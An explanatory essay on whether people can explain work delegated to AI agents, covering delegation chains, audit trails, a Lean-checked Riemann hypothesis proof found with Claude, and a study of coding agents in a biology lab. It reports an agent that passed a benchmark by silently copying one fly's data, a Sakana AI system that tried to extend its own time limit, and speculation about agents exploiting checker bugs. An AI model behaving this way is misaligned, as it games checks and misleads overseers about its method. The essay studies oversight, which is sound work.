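# Can people explain work they delegated to AI agents?

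## What it means to explain work done by AI agents

An AI agent is software that works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as web browsers, databases and email accounts. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. People and organisations now give agents whole tasks, and an agent with a large task often passes parts of it to other agents. The person who set the task may later have to explain the work to a director, a customer or a regulator.

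Suppose a purchasing manager at a pump manufacturer asks an agent to compare suppliers of steel castings and recommend the best three. The manager is the *principal*, the person or organisation that sets a goal and for whom others do the work. The agent splits the job into prices, delivery times and quality certificates, and starts another agent for each. An agent that divides up a task in this way is an *orchestrator*, an agent that receives one of the parts is a *subagent*, and the sequence of handovers from manager to orchestrator to subagents is a *delegation chain*. The certificate subagent finds an expired certificate from March on one foundry's website and returns "no valid certificate". The foundry renewed its certificate in April, but the subagent never opened the page with the new one. The orchestrator drops the foundry, which had the best price, and sends the manager three other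 names with a paragraph about each.

An agent's *report* is its own summary of what it did or found. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs during the task. It may include a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. An *audit trail* has to meet a higher standard, because it must be a lasting, ordered record from which someone else can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary as a chronological record that covers an operation "from inception to result".

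### Four questions about one mistake

Some months later the foundry complains, and a director wants to hear about it from the manager. The director could be asking any of four things:

- Is the result correct?
- What did the agents do?
- Why did they do it that way?
- Who answers for it?

*Verification* means checking that a result is correct, which may or may not help someone understand how it was produced. The manager could call all three recommended suppliers and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is a name missing from the report. If the manager then looks up the foundry and finds the April certificate, they will know that the comparison was wrong, but not which agent made the mistake or whether other suppliers were left out in the same way. The manager can learn just as little from a correct result, since goal, plan and execution sometimes don't match even when the final answer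 is right.

A trace records what the agents did, but Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* that traces are often too long and complex for people without technical training. Such a trace is not *legible*, meaning that the person responsible cannot read and understand it in the time available. Their software breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step it marks whether the agent behaved as though a requirement was settled and whether the trace contains evidence for that, separating the agent's own statements from what its tools returned. It then flags the places where behaviour and evidence do not match. In the foundry's case it would probably flag nothing, because the subagent treated the certificate question as settled and a page it had fetched supported that. Vineis and colleagues deliberately do not assess whether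 the final answer is correct, so their method can faithfully describe a process that reached a wrong conclusion.

The director's "why" is harder to answer. The orchestrator might report that the foundry lacked a valid certificate, but that may not be what decided the outcome. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warns about text that looks like an explanation but serves to win approval, and cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people likelier to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Lumbroso wants every consequential choice to be recorded with a condition that would have reversed it. In this case, the condition might be "with a certificate valid today, the foundry would have stayed in the comparison". The manager can test this by supplying the April certificate and rerunning the comparison, preferably several times, since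 a model's output varies between runs. If the foundry still drops out, the missing certificate was not the deciding reason.

Reading the reasoning trace is not enough to explain the work either. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls such traces necessary but insufficient, because they are the model's own account of itself and can differ from what actually drove its behaviour. *Failure attribution*, which identifies the agent and step that caused a task to fail, also leaves some questions unanswered. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) points out that existing methods for it need an explicit error to look for, while a principal may want reasons for a run in which nothing visibly failed, such as the supplier comparison before the foundry complained.

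*Accountability* means being obliged to explain an outcome to others and to bear the consequences. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question the actor and pass judgement. An agent can generate answers to the director's questions, but it has no job, money or licence to lose. Theories of responsibility differ on how to divide responsibility among the manager, the firm and the agent's developer.

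Records help people explain agents' work, up to a point. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. The paper describes a log that shows one agent calling an outside service but omits the agent that ordered the task. The paper's auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. No separate question covers the agent's reasons or whether the result was correct, and the agents could have followed every purchasing rule and still excluded the wrong firm.

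*The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026), an opinion piece by a former security executive, argues that even a complete audit trail can fail to show who understood a decision and who accepted responsibility for it. It cites Danske Bank, whose directors could not answer the Danish regulator's questions about a money-laundering scandal. But the regulator also found that the bank had documented its decisions poorly, so better records might have helped.

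### Handing over a goal

If the manager had written "open these six websites and copy out the price, the delivery time and the date on the newest certificate", there would have been few choices to explain. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguished "close" from "open" delegation in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999). In close delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the contractor just executes it. In open delegation, the client specifies only a result or an abstract action, and the contractor must also look for a plan, apply it and sometimes decide between alternatives. Delegating a goal therefore always means delegating at least one action, and the client may not know which.

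According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, this happens because clients often lack the local, up-to-date knowledge that a full specification would need, not because they are lazy. Our manager did not know which six websites to open, and finding out was part of the delegated work. But a contractor who is better at solving problems is also more likely to return something that differs from what the client expected.

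Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation transfers authority and responsibility along with the work, and that the authority can include permission to delegate further. Each handover involves choices that the principal does not see. The orchestrator interpreted the manager's word "best" as price, delivery and certificates, and the subagent interpreted "valid certificate" as the date on the first certificate it found. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) identifies the step from what the principal meant to what the agent understood as one of the first places where delegation can fail, with any difference carrying over into later behaviour. More information is lost when results are passed back. The subagent reduced a web page and a date to three words, and the orchestrator left those words out.

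The people and agents in such a chain may carry out a plan "that nobody knows fully", as Falcone and Castelfranchi put it, even though each part is known to at least one agent. The certificate subagent had no information that its answer would eliminate the cheapest bidder. The orchestrator had no information that the answer was based on a single page, and the manager knew neither fact.

Checking runs into the same difficulty. Tomašev and colleagues note that when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often cannot monitor C directly. They propose that B check C's work and give A an *attestation*, a signed statement by one party that another did or checked the work. A then has to judge how well B checks. This is more practical than having A watch every agent, but a problem can go unnoticed even when the attestation is true, as it would have been if it said that the certificate subagent had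 completed its task.

### Explaining a model and explaining a course of action

Most research on making AI understandable has focused more narrowly on single models. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) defines *interpretability* as a person's ability to understand the cause of a model's decision, and *explainability* as the techniques that make this possible. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look inside the network for the computation behind an output. Other techniques, including the commonly used SHAP, don't require examining the network's internals. SHAP divides the credit for one prediction among the input features by averaging what each feature adds across all combinations of the others.

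A perfect account of the certificate subagent's network would show why the model, given the March certificate and its instructions, produced "no valid certificate". But a careful clerk with the same page and instructions might have written the same words. The mistake happened because nobody opened the other page and the orchestrator asked for a verdict without asking for the evidence. Explaining a course of action means saying which agent did what, on what information, and how one step led to the next, and much of that is outside any network.

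Zhu and colleagues make the general point that an explanation of any single step can account for the action at that step without accounting for the failure of the run. A misreading at one step may narrow the reasoning two steps later, change the choice of tool two steps after that and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. Explanations of different components also come in different units (pixels, words, logged actions), so they can't be added up on a common scale. SHAP's averaging fails for a related reason: it needs a score for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of *n* components, but most combinations of an agent system's parts do nothing. Without the orchestrator, for example, the system produces no comparison to score.

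Chaduvula and colleagues tried both kinds of explanation. On a conventional task, sorting job adverts into IT and other work, feature rankings for the simpler of two models stayed fairly stable when the researchers altered the input (a rank correlation of 0.86). They then took traces from an agent working on fifty airline customer-service tasks and had another language model check each trace for six kinds of fault without knowing the outcome. The agent lost track of the state of its task in 53% of failed runs, compared with 19% of successful ones. SHAP, applied to these fault labels, could rank the faults by importance across all the runs but could not locate what had gone wrong in a particular run, whereas the trace readings could identify the constraint the agent had broken. The sample was small, though, and an AI did the labelling. Incorrect tool use also appeared more often in successful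 runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so a flagged fault is worth investigating but may not be the cause of a failure.

Even a single step can be hard to explain. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) could often correct a small model's errors but only partly explain them. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chose actions on live websites from a list of those available. In about a third of 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list, often a search box that suited its plan but did not exist. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, could predict the error before the model had written a word. Given one bad action and one good one, the probe rated the bad one as riskier about four times in five. Pushing the network's activity along the direction the probe had found corrected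 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of valid actions. However, a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, and adjusting selected components of the network fixed at most 8.9% of errors.

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) offers a more hopeful view. It argues that groups of language-model agents are unusually open to study because a researcher can question each agent, probe its network and examine what it leaves behind in a shared workspace. These methods are most useful together. In the foundry's case, the subagent's answer to a question about its sources would be much more informative alongside a log of the pages it had opened.

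### Relying on work one cannot explain

People would delegate very little to anyone if they had to understand every step. Employers sign accounts they could not have prepared, patients accept operations they could not describe, and airline passengers do not know how the pilot lands the plane. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions, and proposes the same for AI agents. An agent would act freely within agreed limits, ask at the boundary, and stop or escalate beyond it.

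Lumbroso describes having AI agents build a whole mobile application without needing to read the code. He tested whether the app let a person do what he had specified, looked at screenshots, and read the reasons the agents gave for each design choice. He could check the reasons that concerned the app's purpose. He could also read and challenge the reasons about the code, but only someone else could verify them. This is one practitioner's account of his own project, with no comparison case, but it shows oversight that relied on more than the agents' own claims.

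The comparison with experts has a limit. A passenger doesn't need to understand the landing because a licensed pilot does, and because investigators can check a flight recorder if it goes badly. Human discretion without such safeguards causes trouble too. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently by race for defendants with identical risk scores. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern emerged only later, in the statistics.

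A principal sometimes needs an explanation, but sometimes a check on the result is enough. For Tomašev and colleagues, much depends on how easily someone can verify the outcome. Mathematical proofs and code with good tests require little trust in whoever produced them, while open-ended research requires either a trusted delegate or laborious oversight. They also call for stricter control over irreversible actions, and for monitoring the process when the method matters as much as the outcome. If the manager had asked for any one certified foundry below a certain price, a phone call would have settled whether the answer was good. But "the best three" is a claim about every supplier in the market, including those the report leaves out. The foundry that complained wants to know why it lost the business, and checking that the other three are sound would not answer that.

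## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checked before it was understood

Mathematicians can use a computer to check a proof if it is written in the right form, whereas a purchasing manager has no program that can determine whether three foundries are really the best in the market. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Anthropic's language model Claude, and he released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. About a day later other mathematicians had confirmed that the proof was correct, but they still could not say why the theorem was true.

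The Riemann zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

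### What Alpöge could explain himself

Alpöge was about as well prepared as a principal can be. He had planned to work on this problem since his student days, and he chose the approach, which descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles the corresponding, much easier question for function fields. Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered Claude from there towards the real problem. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

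One step illustrates what he meant. The proof relies on theta lifts, a construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or roughly a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this detail alone to astonish other number theorists.

He said he had little mastery of the more advanced symmetric functions the argument needed. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he paraphrased Claude's summary, which he warned might make no sense. Claude also compiled the timeline of the discovery, which starts on 6 October. Although he had set the goal, for some of the central steps he could offer only Claude's report and the checked code, not his own explanation.

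Alpöge said he decided not to publish a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the following Monday he said the number had been a joke, that he had let the text grow for fun, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. The real length was about 60,000 pages. This fourfold error made no difference to the theorem, because nobody was relying on Alpöge's word. For most delegated work, an error that large would be a reason to doubt the rest of the account given by the person who delegated it.

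### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that, given any two propositions `p` and `q` and a proof `h` that both hold (`∧` means "and"), `q` and `p` hold, in that order. The second line proves this by putting the second half of `h` first and the first half second. Lean works out what the second line proves and compares that with the statement in the first line. If someone wrote `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, Lean would report an error, because there would be a proof of `p` where the statement requires a proof of `q`.

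Longer proofs consist of many steps of this kind. Whether a person, a search program or a language model produced them, a small program called the *kernel* has to accept the finished proof. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore doesn't need to read the proof, even if it is 17 million lines long. They still have to read the statement, the definitions of its terms, and the list of axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof.

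The axioms matter because authors can add their own. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by declaring it an axiom, and the kernel would accept it. But Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) ran this command on Alpöge's theorems, and it listed only the three standard axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean routinely uses.

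In other fields, a faulty method can produce an answer that passes the check, as in the biology case in the next section. Lean checks at least the logical part of the method, but not how Claude found the argument, which could have involved any number of wrong turns.

The kernel is still software, so it can have bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean could display a bogus, very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls that such discoveries spiked that year because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Some people also began to wonder whether an agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug to exploit instead.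 Breitner has seen no agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

The usual precaution is to export the proof to a plain file and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that the checkers don't all share the same mistake. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The formal proof assumes that set theory is sound, as most of mathematics does.

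### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. Torres (2026) includes them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the first reactions. Buzzard's first question was whether the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians have in mind. The other three were whether Lean can compile the code, whether the result it proves really is that theorem, and whether it gets past the kernel only because of a bug. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the organisation behind Lean. Mathlib is the shared library of formal mathematics on which Alpöge's code builds.

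Only the first question needs a human reader. In Mathlib's version, the hypothesis is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A mathematician can understand this in a minute, though the definition of the zeta function takes longer. More importantly, neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, and specialists had reviewed it since. The supplier comparison had no statement that others had already written and reviewed, because the orchestrator worked out for itself what the manager meant by "best".

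Alpöge's release also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help mathematicians study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The wording of these statements did come with the release, so it needed closer reading. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes genuine zeros that are not on the critical line. Writing "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" there would make the theorem false, and a sound checker would then reject any proof of it. A clause that excluded too many zeros would be more dangerous, because the theorem could then be true, provable and much weaker than the one mathematicians wanted, and no checker would reject it.

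Compiling the code was simple but slow. It has 175,187 modules, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported file.

Buzzard's third question is necessary because a theorem's name doesn't guarantee what it states. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine a term so that a theorem named `riemannHypothesis` states something trivial. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly.

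For the fourth question, the communities relied on Lean's own kernel, on con-leche and a second checker with the same kind of guarantee, and on several others in different programming languages. Sutherland's log also records that older copies of two checkers declined the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they did not support one kind of definition in the code. A newer version of con-leche did support it. Another checker reached its default step limit on five modules and passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. Two runs were still going when he posted his results on the evening of 20 November.

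Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did Michael Rubinstein (2026), whose page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* documents a second full set of checks. The agents only operated the checkers, and the outcome does not depend on the agents' honesty, even though Claude was helping to check its own proof. Sutherland published the exported proof (a 7.7-gigabyte download), digital fingerprints of the files and the commands to run. On a large enough machine, con-leche checks the whole proof in under four minutes. Anyone who suspects that an agent misreported the result can repeat the check without an agent.

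### How far the explanation has come

In the days after the release, Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Other mathematicians could recognise the proof's ingredients, which is far from following its argument. Torres reports that Terence Tao, on a first look, saw much of the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with symmetry, and that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saw most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

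*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, quickly provided an outline of the proof. It divides the argument into fourteen components and shows how they fit together. The proof studies a weighted sum over the primes up to *x*, after subtracting the expected value. It shows that certain combinations of such sums never exceed *x*<sup>1/2+9ε</sup> on some arbitrarily late stretches from *Y* to *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>, with ε as small as one likes. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this bound. So no zeros lie to the right of the line with real part 1/2, and because the zeros come in mirror-image pairs, none lie to the left either.

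The second half of this is analysis that specialists know well. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the ceiling, which uses the theta lifts, and the written accounts become less detailed at about the same point. Rubinstein's guide, a working draft that grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Olga Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves an arithmetic bound underived. The day before, hundreds of mathematicians had filled a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne, which Plus Maths used as the starting point for *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

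The proof's code has shrunk much faster than people have come to understand it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein says it is about 76,000 lines long in a compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one. The compact edition is less than 1/200 the length of the original, which suggests that Alpöge was right about how much of the original was unnecessary. The rewritten proof passed six checkers the next day. A specialist could conceivably read 76,000 lines, but that would be an unusual way to learn the subject.

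An explanation written after a proof has been checked may not match the proof that was checked. Torres summarises an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. They found that the two proofs did not correspond, so the successful Lean check was no evidence that the written argument was correct. Torres points out that the Riemann release avoided this problem by having no written proof. The problem can arise once someone writes one. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems, and a fluent account of a step is no evidence that the checked code takes the same step. He partly addresses this by saying which inputs he takes from the Lean code and listing what remains to be written up. Any agent's report can likewise be readable and plausible without matching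 the trace.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that code nobody can follow does not do what a proof should do. Through most of history, they argue, a mathematician had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true in order to prove it, and could then pass those ideas on. A proof also gives readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking someone's word for it, since each of them could in principle go through it alone. They concede that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The standard defence is that someone could always expand these proofs into complete formal ones, which makes the formal version look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

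Their argument about certainty is not very convincing. People who run con-leche on their own computers don't have to trust Alpöge. They do have to trust the checker and the computer, but readers of a conventional paper also rely on the theorems it cites, and few of them have worked through all of those.

A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Because the proof was readable, they could say where the problems were. Still, given what was known that evening, the unreadable proof Alpöge had released was more likely to be correct.

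The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, and the remaining objection concerns what mathematicians want from a proof. They hope to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and a proof whose ideas they don't understand gives them only the fact that the theorem is true. Most of those who accept the Lean proof agree, but think the understanding can come after the checking. In a post that Torres summarises, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because he considered a Lean certificate the strongest check there is. He also expected that distilling the ideas would take years. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by saying they looked forward to the work of explaining those ideas.

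Tao had argued for such a shift before any of this happened. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he asked his colleagues to put less weight on generating proofs, especially on being first, and more on what he calls digestion. This means exposition, refereeing, publication and finally canonicalization, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett). According to Torres, on 20 November Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how digested they were, and put the Riemann proof last.

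In his essay *Understanding Proofs* (2008), the logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad treats understanding a proof as a collection of abilities, including the ability to give an overview of it, point out the key steps, answer a sceptic's challenge to a particular inference and adapt the argument to another problem. On this view understanding comes in degrees, and by early December mathematicians had some of it. They could outline the Riemann proof and say where the difficulty lay. But if a sceptic challenged the main inequality, the published guides contained only a partial reduction and a reference to the Lean code.

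Mathematicians have accepted a theorem on similar terms before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations and used a computer to check them, which no person could realistically do by hand. Some mathematicians objected, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that such a proof brought something like experiment into mathematics. In the 1990s a second team cut the number of configurations to 633, still using a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. These later proofs made the theorem more certain but did not make the case-checking more enlightening. Appel and Haken could fully explain their strategy, and only the repetitive checking was beyond human reach, whereas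 people cannot yet explain the central idea of the Riemann proof.

### Readable proofs and disputed credit

Other AI proofs have been easier to absorb. Torres reports that Tao ranked three results by how well they had been digested. The first was a human-readable proof about blowup in the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without friction. Blowup means that some quantity in the flow grows without limit in a finite time. The second was a readable but still incomplete proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. AI had a part in all three results, so an AI origin doesn't in itself make a proof obscure.

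Checking a proof with a kernel does not settle who deserves credit for it. De Toffoli and Duede recount that OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result, from September, set off a heated dispute over how much human mathematicians and the AI had each contributed. In June, an interdisciplinary group of researchers had already drawn up the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for using AI in mathematics. It includes calls for open science and for mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Critics think that AI companies have disregarded many of these guidelines.

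Lean can trace every earlier theorem a proof uses, down to the axioms, but it doesn't record who first had the ideas. A model that has learned from the literature may also use someone's method without naming them. For the Riemann proof, people are reconstructing that history by hand. The second version of Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Lean code draws on.

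## A biology laboratory: the right number by the wrong method

A Lean check covers every step of a proof, but you can't tell from an agent's number how the agent got it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory where an agent got the right numbers by the wrong method. The scientists discovered this only because they went back and checked how the agent had produced them.

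The study, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The biologists and computer scientists there turn ordinary laboratory work, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot, into repeatable tasks. They run the agents under fixed conditions, without watching them work, and then examine the outputs, traces and failures. They want to know whether an agent can do the task in a way that scientists would accept, not only whether its answer is correct.

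### One fly for the whole group

The data for one task came from videos of fruit flies, recorded while a small LED turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off first, and only then to average across the flies.

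The agent's results file gave the average with the light on, the average with it off and the difference between them. All three were within the benchmark's tolerance, the margin of error it allows around the reference answer, so the agent passed if judged on its output alone. But when the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had skipped the averages for individual flies. It had picked one fly with a lot of labelled data and, in effect, copied that fly's data to stand for all the others. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the true group averages. The fieldnotes on meetings with the lead researcher, whom the study calls Ryo, describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

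An invented example with four flies shows how this can happen. Speeds are in millimetres per second.

| Fly | Light off | Light on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 18.0 | +12.0 |
| B | 12.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| C | 10.2 | 14.1 | +3.9 |
| D | 11.8 | 13.9 | +2.1 |
| **Average** | **10.0** | **14.0** | **+4.0** |

An agent that used only fly C would report 10.2, 14.1 and +3.9, and would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.5. It would fail the same test if it used only one of the other three flies.

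The flies respond very differently, though. Fly A triples its speed and fly B slows down. The standard error is a common measure of how uncertain an average is. For these four changes it is 2.9 (their standard deviation, 5.9, divided by the square root of four). The average change is only 4.0, so these flies are weak evidence that the light speeds flies up at all. If an agent copies fly C four times, all four changes are the same, so the standard error is zero and the average, though almost unchanged, looks certain.

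The real task asked for a summary made up of averages, which would not have shown which of the two procedures was used. To explain the numbers, the team needed a record of the run and a reader who knew that the laboratory averages by fly first.

### Labels that are one frame out

Ryo also showed Passi and Singh a task about how flies walk. The agent has to label each moment of a leg's movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is moving through the air. Software records the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent calculates speeds from these positions, smooths them because the raw values are jagged, and labels speeds below 20 millimetres per second as stance and those above as swing. The labels only make sense while the fly is walking, since a fly also moves its legs when grooming. The agent therefore has to match the speeds to a second file that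 records which frames show the fly walking.

Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language that scientists often use, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label can end up one frame away from the movement it describes, even though the code runs without errors. If a leg switches between stance and swing every ten frames, the shift would mislabel only one frame in ten, so the labels would pass a test that required 90% agreement with the correct ones.

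Ryo first checks a line plot of the left and right front leg tips over about two seconds. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should go up as the other goes down. If the lines don't alternate, something went wrong before the labelling began. He then looks at a plot of the smoothed speed, with the cutoff drawn as a dotted line and the walking periods shaded.

These plots show only the few things the labels depend on, so a biologist can take them in quickly. They leave out almost everything else the agent did, including the files it opened and the commands it ran. Passi and Singh likewise recommend that agent builders show users the cues they need to notice a failure, because a complete scrolling log, though easy to provide, is hard to use. The choice of method also matters, because a cutoff is a rule Ryo can see on the screen. He accepted that a trained classifier could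 label the legs validly too.

Someone could miss a one-frame shift in the plots, because the two lines may still alternate and the shaded periods may still seem to be in the right place. To rule one out, they would have to zoom in to single frames and compare where the speed crosses the cutoff with where the label changes. They would only do that if they already knew this kind of error happens.

### From goal to plan to execution

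Passi and Singh use the term *goal-plan-execution gap* for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can make mistakes at either stage. In the speed task, the goal was appropriate and the output was acceptable, but the execution left out the step that made the average scientifically meaningful. In another example, the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

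The study also distinguishes an agent's *working* from a *method*. A method is an agreed way of doing a task, which other people can reproduce or dispute. An agent's working is whatever it did on a given occasion, and may include shortcuts that don't appear in the result. When a claim's credibility depends partly on the method, checking the result therefore can't replace checking the method.

According to Passi and Singh, a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

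- *Knowledge*: they understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation*: they can see and interpret its intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- *Control*: they can restrict its tools, data and courses of action.
- *Intervention*: they can stop or correct it in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The biology team could have rerun the speed task at any time, but they had no reason to until they looked at the steps. Passi and Singh found that builders mostly provide ways to intervene and some control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. Users without that account may still get the blame when something goes wrong.

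People can oversee an agent before, during or after its work. The team discovered the substituted fly by auditing the work afterwards. Auditing takes effort because the logs can be very long, and asking the agent to explain itself is a poor alternative.

Monitoring during the run could catch a mistake before later steps build on it. The study's example is Ryo's leg plot, but his team was not watching agents live, so the study offers little direct evidence of how well live monitoring works. Other evidence suggests that people seldom do it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and when they reviewed finished work, many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had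 done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. If the plan had looked sensible, neither habit would have exposed the fly error, because the numbers had passed.

*Steering* means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The biology team disagreed about how much guidance to give. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would only assemble work the scientists had already done. A sparse prompt leaves more of the method to the agent and makes its assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. An instruction to average each fly separately would probably have prevented the error, but a scientist who has to spell out every step like that gains much less from delegating.

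### How much one laboratory can show

The study is qualitative, and its two fly cases come from one laboratory and concern benchmark tasks. The fieldnotes it cites date from October to December 2025, so newer agents may make fewer such mistakes. Passi and Singh don't report how many runs contained this kind of hidden error, so the cases show that such errors can happen but not how often.

The benchmark probably understates the problem, because a scientist with a new question lacks the reference answer the laboratory had. If an agent doing real research had picked fly A from the invented example, no test would have rejected its figure of +12.0.

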